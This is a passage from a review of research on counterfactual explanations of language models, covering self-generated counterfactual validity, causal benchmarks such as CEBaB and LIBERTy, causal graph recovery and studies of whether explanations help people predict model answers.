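Testing a model's counterfactual in a fresh conversation is important. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) tested seven models on six datasets, including school mathematics problems. For the mathematics problems, they asked each model to rewrite the problem so that the answer would be a specified number, 1 to 10 higher than the model's first answer. They then gave the model the new problem twice, once in a fresh conversation and once with the first answer and the rewriting request still in the conversation.

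| Model | Wanted number, fresh conversation | Wanted number, earlier messages in view |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 4% | 17% |
| Llama 70B | 13% | 61% |
| Mistral 7B | 6% | 52% |
| Mistral 24B | 0% | 86% |
| Gemma 9B | 2% | 21% |
| Gemma 27B | 6% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 3% | 54% |

If the model can still see the original request when its counterfactual is checked, it can repeat the number it was asked for. Mistral 24B's explanations appear mostly valid when tested that way, but none was valid in a fresh conversation. Keeping the earlier messages in view can also lower measured validity, as it did for the DeepSeek model on sentences from film reviews, where validity fell from 92 to 54 per cent.

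The figures for mathematics are very low partly because the test is hard. In one problem, Ken puts 2 pounds of jelly beans in a box, adds brownies until the weight triples, adds another 2 pounds of jelly beans and then doubles the total, which makes 16 pounds. The model had to change the problem so that its answer would be 25, and it raised the first weight to 3 pounds. The correct answer to the new problem is 22, but the model answered 26. A first weight of 3.5 pounds would have given 25.

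The model's answer changed from 16 to 26, so the new problem is a counterfactual under the standard definition. It failed only because Dehghanighobadi and colleagues required one particular number. They also told the models to answer without showing their working, which makes calculation errors more likely. The 0 to 13 per cent in a fresh conversation therefore reflects arithmetic errors as well as poor self-knowledge, and isn't comparable with a flip rate on a two-label task.

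Validity was higher on the other datasets but uneven. One dataset described people's jobs, education and other details, and the models judged whether each person earned more than $50,000. Llama 70B's rewrites changed its answer 67 per cent of the time. Mayne and colleagues found 100 per cent validity for a Llama model of the same size, but their version of the task used only two features. In the fuller task, the model edited about 9 per cent of the text, and a small edit among many details can easily leave the answer unchanged.

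Some models often failed to produce a rewrite that could be checked for validity. Gemma 9B produced a usable one for only 0.2 per cent of these descriptions and 19 per cent of the mathematics problems.

### Do larger models explain themselves better?

Kalyvas and colleagues found that larger models more often produce counterfactuals that flip their own label. They tested ten Llama and Qwen models, from 1 to 72 billion parameters, on film reviews and on whether one sentence follows from another. The correlation between model size and flip rate was 0.87, and the rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. On film reviews, the smallest Llama model flipped its own label 4 per cent of the time and the largest 89 per cent.

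Mayne and colleagues saw no clear link between a model's general ability and its results. The two findings can be reconciled, partly because the studies cover different model sizes. The smallest model of disclosed size in the tables experiment has 27 billion parameters, and most of the improvement that Kalyvas and colleagues found comes below that size. Between Qwen's 32- and 72-billion-parameter models, the average flip rate fell from 91.5 to 90.5 per cent, whereas a rise of 12 points per doubling would predict a gain of 14 points.

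The tasks also have different requirements. To turn a negative review into a positive one, a model needs to know what praise looks like, which is common knowledge. In their basic request, Kalyvas and colleagues ask for an edit that would change what "the classifier" predicts, without telling the model that it is the classifier. In their illustration, a film that was "dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" becomes "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". Almost any competent classifier would label the two versions differently, so the edit doesn't show which of the three complaints mattered.

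A small model may fail here because it edits or labels badly, and neither problem has much to do with whether it can locate its own decision boundary. Finding the cheapest house that a particular model values above $1.5 million does depend on locating that boundary, because general knowledge about houses only indicates which changes would raise the price.

Kalyvas and colleagues also asked for minimal edits, but they had no way to identify the nearest counterfactual. They measured how much of the original text the edits kept. With the basic request, Qwen 72B's edits to film reviews had a closeness score of 0.78, meaning they changed about a fifth of the text by edit distance. Kalyvas and colleagues rightly say that such scores don't show that an edit is the smallest possible. Their high flip rates therefore resemble the results Mayne and colleagues got when they allowed any change.

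In Dehghanighobadi and colleagues' results, larger models tend to produce valid counterfactuals more often than smaller ones. Across 18 comparisons between the small and large versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma on six datasets, the larger model has the higher validity in 12, the smaller in 5, and one is a tie. The paper nevertheless states that smaller models tend to do better, which would contradict the effect of scale.

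### Edits that look more human

Kalyvas and colleagues also tried asking the model for a rationale first. The model listed the words that had caused its label, then changed as few of those words as possible. To see whether the edits resembled human reasoning, they used film reviews and sentence pairs in which people had marked the evidence for the right label, and measured the share of each model's edits that fell within the marked passages.

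That share averaged 46 per cent when the model gave a rationale first and 40 per cent with the basic request. The edits were also usually smaller. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that asking for a rationale makes the explanations look better but makes them less faithful, by which they mean that the edits flip the label less often.

The second half of that conclusion depends on what the rationale condition is compared with. Averaged over all models and both tasks, the flip rate was 63 per cent with a rationale, 62 per cent with the basic request and 65 per cent when the model wrote its edit in the same conversation as its first answer. The rate with a rationale was therefore two or three points lower than in the shared conversation, but no lower than with the basic request.

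The three largest Qwen models, however, did consistently worse with a rationale. On film reviews, their average flip rate fell from 89 per cent with the basic request to 80 per cent, and each model also did slightly worse on sentence pairs. Both Llama models with at least 8 billion parameters improved on film reviews, so size alone doesn't explain the drop.

A flip rate measures validity rather than faithfulness. Agreement with people is also weak evidence of faithfulness, because a model may have learned which words people would mark while basing its prediction on something else, such as the score at the end of a review.

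### Medical questions and medical models

Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) report the closest test to a specialised use in *Beyond Accuracy*. They gave six models 150 medical exam questions each and asked for the smallest realistic change to each case that would make a particular other answer correct. Each model then answered the cases it had rewritten. Of the 900 attempts, 228 (25.3 per cent) were valid.

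In one valid attempt, the question asked for the loading dose of heparin, a blood thinner, for a patient weighing 50 kilograms. The dose is 60 × 50 × 0.5, or 1,500 units, and the target was 3,000 units. The model doubled the patient's weight, and its answer changed to 3,000. In a failed attempt, the patient was a young man with inflammation in separate stretches of his bowel. The model changed the patient to a young woman, but its answer stayed the same.

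| Model | Exam accuracy | Valid counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | 87.1% | 63.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 82.9% | 25.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 81.6% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 79.4% | 24.7% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 71.9% | 10.7% |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 55.0% | 18.0% |

The DeepSeek model answered four in five questions correctly but produced a valid counterfactual for only one in ten. A model can therefore answer a question correctly without being able to identify a change that would lead to a different answer.

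The failures resemble those on the small tables. In 385 of the 672 invalid attempts, the change was reasonable but did not change the answer. In another 175, the answer changed, but the model altered more of the case than necessary. Counting those 175 as valid would raise the total to 403 of 900, or 45 per cent, so the definition of validity makes a large difference.

The test may also have included impossible targets, because the target was always the first answer option that differed from the model's own, however far-fetched. For the patient with bowel inflammation, the target was a finding that would point to another disease, and perhaps no small change to the case would make it correct. Mayne and colleagues could rule out this problem because they had every row, but a medical case has too many possible versions to list.

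No doctors checked the attempts. GPT-4o mini, one of the six models under test, judged the plausibility of 837 of the 900, and MedGemma judged the rest. The models answered at a temperature of 0.7, so some answers may have changed by chance.

MedGemma and OpenBioLLM are general models with further training on medical material. One had by far the highest validity and the other had less than a third of that, but they differ in size as well as training. Deb Purkayastha and colleagues didn't test the base version of either model, so the results don't show whether medical training improved the counterfactuals.

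Nobody appears to have published a study of self-generated counterfactuals that compares a fine-tuned model with its base model, or one that tests the leading models of late 2026. The strongest model in the tables experiment, o3, dates from April 2025, and later models may predict their own answers much better. It can also be hard to get a counterfactual from a fine-tuned model, because one trained to reply only with *urgent* or *not urgent* may reply with a label when asked to rewrite a note.

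### What a knowledge graph could supply

Minimality was measurable in the small tables because the set of permitted changes was finite, and a graph could provide such a set here. Suppose the hospital's note contains four medical phrases and the graph offers ten replacements for each. This gives 40 ways to replace one phrase and 600 ways to replace two. At ten seconds a run, testing all 640 notes would take an hour and 47 minutes. The hospital would then know which counterfactual among those notes was nearest to the original, and how much further away the model's own proposal was.

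*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which tests how well explanations help to predict a model's answers, takes its set of alternative inputs from real tables instead of a graph. This keeps each alternative realistic. The paper measures distance by the number of features that differ. A graph also makes it possible to rank the replacements by their distance in its hierarchy.

But a list of permitted values and a distance formula don't seem to be enough for a model to find its own counterfactual. Mayne and colleagues gave their models the full list and an exact formula. The reasoning models could apply the formula almost perfectly, but their proposals matched a nearest counterfactual only 14.9 per cent of the time. They lacked information about where their own answers change, which a knowledge graph doesn't contain. If the hospital fine-tunes its model again, the boundary between answers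 may move while the graph stays the same.

The knowledge has to come from running the model, as it does in MiCE and in the word swaps based on WordNet. In *Mind the Gap*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025) had models write several candidates at a high temperature and checked each one. This solved the problem of validity and was on average 16 times faster than the scoring method SHAP. If each attempt had an independent 20 per cent chance of being valid, 14 attempts would give a 96 per cent chance of at least one success. But the attempts are unlikely to be independent, since a model that misjudges its boundary for one note may keep making the same mistake.

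An overshooting proposal can be a useful starting point. If the model changes four phrases and the label flips, there are only 14 ways to undo some but not all of the changes, and a program can test every one. The graph could then suggest milder replacements for the phrases that mattered. The program would have to test those too, because moving further in one direction can cross the decision boundary more than once. In an example from *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026), increasing an applicant's working hours flips a bank model's decision, but increasing them further undoes the flip. That model is a random forest, but a language model's boundary may be no simpler.

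## Testing explanations where the true effect of a change is known

A flipped label shows that something in the edited text mattered, but not necessarily the feature cited in the explanation. Suppose a language model rewrites the hospital's note to remove the chest pain and produces "Man, 58, routine visit, on warfarin". The label changes to *not urgent*, and the explanation is that the chest pain mattered. But the rewrite also dropped the sweating and added "routine visit", and either change may have flipped the label. For the same reason, the high flip rates of some self-generated counterfactuals don't show that the explanations are correct.

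To check the explanation, a researcher needs another version of the note that differs only in the chest pain and whatever would change along with it. Running the model on both versions then shows the effect of that concept (a property of the text that people can name). The main difficulty is working out what else would change.

### Which symptoms change with a diagnosis

A knowledge graph records how things are related. For example, it might contain (light sensitivity, symptom of, migraine) and (fever, symptom of, influenza). If someone changes the diagnosis in a note from migraine to influenza, these triples suggest removing the light sensitivity and adding a fever. They don't show whether this patient's headache should get weaker, or whether treating a symptom would change the disease.

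A causal graph has arrows from causes to effects, so it says what else changes when one thing is changed. If each arrow also has an equation, the result is a structural causal model. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, a benchmark for explanation methods, supply one for three diseases. Each symptom is absent (0), mild (1) or strong (2). The rule for headaches is

$$\text{headache} = 0.7\,[\text{migraine}] + 0.4\,[\text{sinusitis}] + 0.3\,\text{light sensitivity} + 0.3\,\text{congestion} + \varepsilon$$

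A bracket equals 1 if the patient has that disease and 0 otherwise, and the program rounds the result to 0, 1 or 2. The noise $\varepsilon$ represents everything else about the patient that affects her headache. To find out how the same patient would have felt with influenza, one changes the disease to influenza and keeps her noise values. The table shows this calculation with the benchmark's equations and invented noise values.

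| Symptom | Noise | With migraine | With influenza |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dizziness | 0.3 | 1.2, mild | 0.3, absent |
| Light sensitivity | 0.8 | 1.7, strong | 0.8, mild |
| Nasal congestion | 0.2 | 0.2, absent | 0.6, mild |
| Facial pain | 0.1 | 0.1, absent | 0.1, absent |
| Fever | 0.1 | 0.1, absent | 0.7, mild |
| Weakness | 0.6 | 0.6, mild | 1.3, mild |
| Headache | 0.3 | 1.6, strong | 0.9, mild |

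She keeps some of her light sensitivity, which the triples would have removed. Her weakness stays mild, although weakness is typical of influenza.

The effects of a change also depend on the direction of the arrows. If her light sensitivity disappears, her migraine stays, because light sensitivity doesn't cause it, but her headache falls from 1.6 to 1.0, which is mild. The total effect of light sensitivity on a model's diagnosis includes the effect of the milder headache, while the direct effect excludes it by holding the headache at strong. An explanation has to make clear which of the two it estimates.

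### Restaurant reviews rewritten by people

Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) built *CEBaB*, the first large benchmark of this kind for text, from 2,299 real restaurant reviews. They paid people to rewrite each review so that its opinion of the food, service, ambience or noise became positive, negative or unstated, with everything else unchanged. In a shortened example, a "rude waiter" becomes a "friendly waiter" while the lobster and the decor stay excellent. The benchmark has 15,089 texts, and five people gave each one a star rating.

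They then fine-tuned BERT to predict the star ratings. Changing a review's opinion of the food from negative to positive raised BERT's predictions by 1.90 stars on average, close to the 1.84-star rise in people's ratings. An explanation method has to estimate such effects for each review without seeing the rewritten version.

Most of the methods they tested did worse than a simple baseline called matching, which looks for another original review with the wanted combination of opinions and uses the model's output on that review. Dervakos and colleagues do something similar when they explain a photograph by pointing to another real one.

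Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, then got much better results on the same reviews by asking ChatGPT to rewrite each one with one opinion changed and the others held fixed. With three worked examples in the prompt, the average error was 0.30, compared with 0.52 for the best matching method, an encoder they had trained for the purpose, and 0.66 for picking at random from the reviews with the wanted opinion. The encoder's error fell to 0.09 when they added the human-written counterfactuals to the reviews it could choose from, so it could find a good match when there was one, but the ordinary collection seldom contained one.

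Gat and colleagues also proved that explanations based on approximate counterfactuals always rank concepts in the right order of effect if the approximations are right on average, which a language model can't guarantee. When they asked GPT-4 to weaken the cough in a patient's message, they told it that a cough could affect a sore throat. GPT-4 made the sore throat milder in one rewrite and largely ignored the possible effect in another, and a causal graph without equations allows both results.

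### How LIBERTy makes a matched pair

Restaurant reviews are short, and CEBaB's four concepts don't influence one another. Its counterfactuals also depend on how an editor imagines the changed review. Toker and colleagues, who released LIBERTy in January 2026, replace the editor with a process whose every step they know:

1. A program draws a value for each concept from the equations and random noise, starting with the causes.
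2. It draws a persona, such as a psychiatric technician who watches birds, and a template that sets the structure of the text.
3. GPT-4o writes the text from the concept values, the persona and the template. It does not see the causal graph. At a temperature of zero, it should write the same text whenever it gets the same prompt.
4. To make the counterfactual, the program changes one concept, keeps the noise, the persona and the template, and recomputes every concept that depends on the changed one.
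5. GPT-4o writes a new text from the updated values.

Without personas and templates, GPT-4o would write one generic text for each combination of concept values. Gemini 1.5 Pro derived the templates for the disease posts from 1,310 real posts on a medical forum.

| Dataset | Text | What the model predicts | Pairs | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | interview with a nurse | no, verbal or physical violence | 1,317 | 351 |
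| Disease | forum post | migraine, sinusitis or influenza | 932 | 311 |
| CV screening | personal statement | weak, promising or strong candidate | 998 | 313 |

Toker and colleagues explained five models. They fine-tuned DeBERTa, T5 and the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 on about 1,500 generated texts per task, using a LoRA adapter for Qwen. They gave Llama-3.1 8B and GPT-4o only instructions, without fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models were right on 49 to 74 per cent of texts. Their mistakes do not invalidate the test, as was also true for the small tables of incomes and houses.

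### Scoring an estimated effect

If $x$ is the original text and $\tilde{x}$ its matched counterfactual, the measured effect is

$$\text{effect} = f(\tilde{x}) - f(x)$$

where $f$ gives the model's probability for each label. Suppose the probabilities for migraine, sinusitis and influenza go from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). The effect is then (−0.3, 0.1, 0.2). If an explanation method estimates (−0.1, 0.1, 0), it has the direction roughly right but the size too small.

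The concept-effect error averages three distances between the measured and estimated effects, which are treated as vectors. For this text, the straight-line distance is 0.28, the difference in length is 0.23, and the cosine distance, which compares only direction, is 0.24. The error is therefore 0.25. A perfect estimate would score 0.

Many explanation methods give importance scores that are not on the scale of probabilities. For these, Toker and colleagues measure order-faithfulness, based on a criterion from Gat and colleagues. For a pair of concept changes, the score is the share of labels for which the method correctly identifies which change has the more positive effect on the label's probability. Suppose a second change has a measured effect of (−0.1, 0, 0.1) and an estimated one of (−0.05, 0, 0.05). Subtracting these from the first change's effects gives (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1) for the measured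 effects and (−0.05, 0.1, −0.05) for the estimates. The signs agree for migraine and sinusitis but not for influenza, so the score is 2/3.

Both scores compare an estimate with what the model did, unlike Li and colleagues' test, which relied on resemblance to the answer.

### Matching overtakes rewriting

The table shows average results over the five models and three datasets. LEACE, which erases a concept from a model's internal values, ran only on the disease posts and the fine-tuned models.

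| Method | Error (lower is better) | Order-faithfulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching with a fine-tuned encoder | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching by predicted concept values | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching by general sentence similarity | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Rewriting by Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| LEACE | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Rewriting had comfortably beaten matching on CEBaB. Calderon and Reichart worked on both papers, so the reversal counts against their own earlier conclusion. Toker and colleagues argue that people and language models edit text in much the same way, changing as little as possible, so a benchmark with human edits rewards a language model for editing like a person. LIBERTy's counterfactuals instead follow from equations that the rewriting model had no access to.

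That is plausible, but the comparison also favours matching in other ways. Matching chooses from texts that GPT-4o wrote through the same process as the reference texts, whereas Gemini wrote the rewrites. The best encoder is also a DeBERTa model trained to predict the same labels as the explained models. Its error was 0.16 when it explained the fine-tuned DeBERTa, 0.39 for Qwen and 0.48 for GPT-4o. But on CVs judged by GPT-4o, rewriting had the lower error, at 0.43 against 0.50 for matching.

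Toker and colleagues may not have used their best rewriting prompt either. The prompt they chose tells Gemini which concepts to hold fixed and which may change as a result, and they describe it as the best of four. But in their results for the fine-tuned models on CVs, a prompt called "Fix All" had a lower error, 0.54 compared with 0.57. Despite its name, the printed version of "Fix All" allows related concepts to change. Using it would not have changed the ranking, since the fine-tuned encoder's average error on the same models and texts was 0.28.

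The reference effects are imperfect because GPT-4o rewrites the whole text, which changes more than the concept and its consequences. In one published pair, the process removes mild weakness from the technician's post, but the new post also has an added sentence about the fulfilment of helping patients and a longer passage on birdwatching. If the model's output changes, these additions may be responsible, which is the same problem that makes a flip rate hard to interpret. The benchmark counts the new wording as part of the effect because the process produced it. To isolate the effect of weakness, one would have to measure how much the output changes when GPT-4o rewords a post without changing any symptom. Some of the best method's error of 0.34 may come from rewording that no method could predict.

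### What the models learned from the equations

For the nurses and the CVs, the equations also give the true effect of each concept on the correct label, so we can check whether fine-tuning taught a model the pattern in its data. Toker and colleagues measure an effect by summing the absolute changes across the three labels. By this measure, changing a nurse's gender has a true effect of 1.27. The effect was 1.31 on Qwen's predictions, 1.19 on DeBERTa's and only 0.74 on T5's.

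The models without fine-tuning generally reacted less to race, gender and age, and Toker and colleagues think their makers trained them to. The results for the nurses don't support this explanation very well. Llama reacted weakly to every concept, including the nurse's department and licence, with effects between 0.21 and 0.23. GPT-4o reacted to race more strongly than any fine-tuned model did, with an effect of 0.72 against a true effect of 0.48. Neither model had seen the invented equations, so there was no reason for their effects to match the true ones.

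Toker and colleagues did not run the base versions of the fine-tuned models on the same pairs, so their results don't show how much of each effect came from fine-tuning.

### Do results on generated text apply to real documents?

Toker and colleagues' main reply to this objection is that the benchmark is about models rather than the world. If a model relies on an invented link between race and education, a good explanation should show this, whether or not the link exists among real applicants. This is a good answer to the complaint that the equations are unrealistic.

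It doesn't show that the same explanation method would be best on real documents. The ranking of rewriting and matching reversed between restaurant reviews and generated posts, so it could easily change again for nurses' notes, which are short and full of abbreviations. Matching also needs texts with known concept values, and a hospital's archive may contain few notes that resemble an unusual patient's.

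They also asked 13 graduates to check the texts. The raters gave them average scores of at least 4.7 out of 5 for fluency, coherence, relevance and consistency. The counterfactuals scored 4.44 for how plausibly the same person might have written them in a parallel world. The raters could find or infer all the intended concept values in the disease posts but only 84.7 per cent of those in the CVs. If a CV never reveals the applicant's social background, changing that background in the equations may change only the wording.

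The last reply is that generated text is becoming realistic because language models write a growing share of real documents. That may be true of personal statements, but it is less convincing for a note that a nurse types between patients. Even if a model generated the note, it might be a different model with a different style.

### Recovering a causal graph from chains of edits

LIBERTy's causal graph describes how the texts were produced. In *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (June 2026), Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues try to recover a graph of how a model gets from a text to its answer. They studied Gemini 2 Flash, Qwen3-14B and gpt-oss-20b, none of which was fine-tuned for the tasks.

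The explained model itself labels the texts, proposes concepts that distinguish the labels, and records which labels each concept supports in each text. With three diseases, a concept can have eight values, one for each combination of diseases it might support, including none.

Real texts cover few combinations of these values, so the model also edits the texts. For example, a program might give the model "I feel a strong headache that gets worse in the light" and ask it to make light sensitivity count less towards migraine. The model could answer with a headache "since this morning". The program keeps the edit if the model now assigns the target concept the intended value and at most one or two other concepts have changed. Otherwise it explains the failure and asks again, up to five times. Each accepted text becomes the starting point for further edits, forming a chain of counterfactuals.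 The program goes through all the concepts 11 times for each original text, and an algorithm that allows loops then infers the arrows.

On LIBERTy's disease posts, all three models produced concepts that matched the symptoms in the equations, but the arrows between the concepts differed. On film reviews and on judging which of two answers is better, both the concepts and the arrows differed.

Nobody knows the true graph of a model's reasoning, so Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues tested their graphs by using them to predict the models' answers. If the arrows are right, the concepts that point directly at the answer should predict it better than other sets of concepts. These concepts did predict better in all nine combinations of model and task, by 2 to 8 percentage points. On the disease posts, they predicted between 63 and 67 per cent of the models' diagnoses, compared with 33 per cent for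 guessing.

This is modest evidence for the arrows, because the comparison is with the average of many other sets, some of them presumably poor, and because a concept can predict an answer without causing it. An arrow between two concepts may also reflect how the model edits texts. If the model usually weakens the headache when it removes light sensitivity, the algorithm may draw an arrow between them even if the model never connects them when it makes a diagnosis. The graphs stopped changing as the chains grew longer, but a consistent editing pattern would also produce a stable graph.

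The researchers could have run a more direct test, because the disease posts come with matched pairs. They could have changed one symptom that has an arrow to the diagnosis and another that has none, then checked whether only the first change affected the model's output. They note that they rely on the model's own reading of its edits, and they suggest checks by people or other models.

### Scoring a method that uses a knowledge graph

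None of the eight methods that Toker and colleagues tested uses a knowledge graph, and nobody appears to have scored a method that does against matched counterfactuals. The closest work is *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026), which evaluates explanations of emotions against a known causal structure. Its graph links facial movements, and the paper does not work with documents.

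LIBERTy's disease posts would suit a first test. The knowledge graph should come from an independent medical source, because one copied from the benchmark's equations would already contain the answer being tested. For each post, the program receives a concept change, such as light sensitivity from strong to absent, and edits the text using only replacements that the graph allows. The estimated effect is the resulting change in the model's output. The researcher compares this estimate with the effect measured on LIBERTy's matched pair, then repeats the test without the graph's restrictions to see whether they made the estimate more accurate.

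The estimate and the reference must measure the same kind of effect. A program that removes only the phrase about light leaves the headache described as strong, so it estimates a direct effect, whereas LIBERTy's pairs measure total effects. The program would therefore lose points even if its edit was correct. To provide a matching reference, the benchmark's equations can be used to generate more pairs in which the other symptoms stay fixed.

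Some methods choose which change to make. The WordNet program, for example, searches for swaps that flip a label. To test such a method, the researcher would first identify which concept the edit changed, then make the same change through the equations to produce a matched post. If the label flips for the edited post but not for the matched one, something other than the named concept probably caused the flip. A method could have a flip rate of 90 per cent and still fail this check most of the time.

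One could also use the same pairs to measure what fine-tuning changed, by subtracting the effect on the base model from the effect on the fine-tuned one, as with the workflow answers. Toker and colleagues' Qwen model would be convenient for this because removing its LoRA adapter recovers the base model.

Testing CFFTLLMExplainer this way would require a different set of equations, because its input is a graph of tools rather than a post. The equations would have to describe workflows in which, for example, the type of data determines the alignment tool, and that tool determines which later steps are possible. The explainer's divergence score is not on the same scale as the model's output, so the test could only compare their order, by checking whether the deletions with the largest divergence also change the model's answer the most.

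## Whether counterfactual explanations help people

An explanation can state the effect of every symptom correctly and still not help the nurse who reads it. Some studies record how much people like an explanation or whether they say they understand it. Others test whether people predict the model's behaviour or use the model better after seeing the explanation, and only these tests measure usefulness. A nurse may like a clear sentence about knee pain and feel that she understands the model, but be no better at predicting how it will label the next note.

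Few studies test counterfactual explanations with people. *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Domnich, Välja and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 100 studies of counterfactual methods. Only 21 per cent included tests with people, and 7 per cent used such tests to compare methods.

### A choice between two birds

Dervakos and colleagues tested their method, which scores edits by distance in a concept hierarchy, on 33 people. They built a knowledge graph from existing annotations of bird photographs. Each person saw one photograph and two counterfactuals showing other species. The graph-based method had picked one, and an earlier method that needs access to the classifier's internals had picked the other. Participants said which bird was closer in meaning to the original, ignoring posture and background.

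| Classifier | Graph-based choice closer | Earlier method's choice closer | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 34.9% | 14.7% | 50.4% |
| VGG-16 | 23.7% | 13.7% | 62.7% |

When people had a preference, they favoured the graph-based choice 70 and 63 per cent of the time. Dervakos and colleagues still call the results similar, because the two methods often picked nearly the same photograph and sometimes the identical one. This is a respectable result for a method that doesn't use the classifier's internals.

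The study asked 33 people to compare pictures and measured perceived similarity, which is closer to liking than to understanding or prediction. Participants did not have to predict a label. They also did not judge worded edits such as "replace the red crown with a black one", so the study did not test the part of the explanation that comes from the graph. The paper's conclusion that the explanations are "understandable, and satisfactory to end-users" goes well beyond what participants were asked.

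### Ratings of thirty scenarios

Domnich and colleagues asked people what they think of counterfactual explanations. They wrote 30 scenarios, each describing a person's situation and the changes that would lead to a better outcome. Most of the material came from running counterfactual algorithms on standard datasets, such as one on income and one on diabetes. They made some scenarios bad on purpose, for example by recommending that the person change their age or have less education.

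The researchers recruited 206 people online and excluded 10 whose answers looked careless. The rest rated every scenario for overall satisfaction, feasibility, consistency, completeness, trust, understandability and fairness on a scale from 1 to 6. They also rated complexity from −2 (too simple) to 2 (too complex).

The other seven ratings all tended to rise with overall satisfaction. They also rose with one another, except for complexity and fairness, so people seem to have judged each scenario as a whole. This makes it hard to tell which quality made an explanation satisfying.

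The least satisfying scenario averaged 1.40 for satisfaction, but no scenario averaged below 3.92 for understandability, so people could find an explanation understandable and still dislike it. However, the understandability ratings measured whether people felt they had understood the phrasing, and nobody tested whether they had.

The trust rating has a similar limit. It measured how strongly participants believed that the suggested changes would bring about the desired outcome. Running the model with those changes can test that belief, but Domnich and colleagues did not compare the ratings with any model's behaviour. Their survey therefore measures how much people liked the explanations and felt they understood them.

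They then trained language models to predict the average ratings, which they had grouped into low, medium and high. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Test | Llama 3 70B before fine-tuning | Llama 3 70B after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen ratings, mostly of scenarios used in training | 57% | 85% |
| Ratings of new scenarios | 59% | 81% |

The ratings rise and fall together, so a model that has learned how people rated a scenario's feasibility can guess how they rated its completeness. Testing on new scenarios is therefore better. On these, fine-tuning raised accuracy for satisfaction from 50 to 88 per cent, but accuracy for trust stayed at 50 per cent. Each figure comes from only six scenarios. Still, it makes sense that trust was hard to predict, since it depends on whether a change would work and not on how the explanation sounds.

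Averages also hide disagreement between people. When the researchers trained a separate model for each of four respondents, three models reached 87 to 90 per cent and the fourth reached only 66 per cent.

### Predicting the answer to a changed question

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, developed a test of prediction called counterfactual simulatability. A reader sees a question, the model's answer and an explanation, then guesses how the model would answer related questions. The share of correct guesses is the explanation's precision:

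$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{x' \in C} \mathbb{1}\left[h(x') = f(x')\right]$$

Here $C$ is the set of related questions for which the explanation implies an answer, $h(x')$ is the reader's guess and $f(x')$ is the model's answer.

In one example, GPT-4 answered "yes" when asked whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. It explained that Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would therefore expect another "yes" for pork belly, but GPT-4 answered "no", so its explanation was misleading about how the model behaves, even though it was sensible.

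On yes-or-no questions that require several facts, precision was about 77 per cent for GPT-3.5's explanations and 81 to 84 per cent for GPT-4's. The study did not test readers without explanations, so they might have guessed equally well from general knowledge. To check the measure, Chen and colleagues made a model justify the answer it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83 to 38 per cent.

People also rated how factually correct and coherent each explanation was. The correlation between these ratings and precision was practically zero (0.012). A method trained to produce explanations that people approve of may therefore not improve people's predictions.

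In this kind of test, people usually read a stated reason for a model's output and then predict its outputs on changed inputs. Counterfactual explanations can be tested the same way. Suppose again that the hospital's model responds only to the word "chest" and to how recent the complaint is. A nurse reads that the model would have labeled one note *not urgent* if "knee" had replaced "chest", and then predicts the model's labels for four new notes.

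| New note | Nurse's guess | Model's label |
|---|---|---|
| "Man, 58, elbow pain since morning" | not urgent | not urgent |
| "Man, 58, jaw pain since morning, sweating" | urgent | not urgent |
| "Man, 58, itchy chest since morning" | not urgent | urgent |
| "Woman, 70, crushing chest pain since morning" | urgent | urgent |

She guesses two of the four correctly, because she took the explanation to mean that the model responds to signs of heart trouble. If she would have made the same guesses without the explanation, it didn't help her. Suppose she then learns that a note about an itchy scar on the chest also changes from *urgent* to *not urgent* when "arm" replaces "chest". She might realise that the word itself matters and get all four right.

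### More confidence than accuracy

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, by Pingjun Hong and Benjamin Roth, added the missing comparison by testing people's predictions with and without an explanation. The 28 volunteers were all students, and most used language models often. They saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and predicted GPT-4's answer to a follow-up question. They then predicted again, this time with GPT-4's explanation of its original answer. The study used 50 starting questions with seven follow-ups each.

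The volunteers' average confidence rose sharply, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but the accuracy of their predictions rose only slightly, from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent. Some of that small gain may have come from seeing each question a second time.

The effect of an explanation depended on the type of follow-up question. Accuracy rose most, from 76 to 82 per cent, when the follow-up was the original question with one or two relevant facts added. When language models wrote the follow-ups freely, accuracy changed by between −2 and +1 percentage points. The hardest follow-ups altered an assumption, for example by turning a question about whether the French king visited Berlin into one about a president. The volunteers got 36 per cent of these right without an explanation and 40 per cent with one, both below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

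The volunteers' written reasons help explain the gap between confidence and accuracy. Volunteers did well when the explanation stated a criterion that applied to the follow-up. But some relied on a persuasive detail that did not determine GPT-4's next answer, and some of them dropped a correct guess because of it.

### Language models in place of readers

Most of the newer tests use a language model in place of human readers, who are slow and expensive. Chen and colleagues found some support for this. On yes-or-no questions, GPT-4 agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with one another (0.49 compared with 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). On a second task, which asked which of two replies the model being explained would prefer, the figures were 0.30 and 0.27. People agreed so little on the second task that a language model can match them without being reliable.

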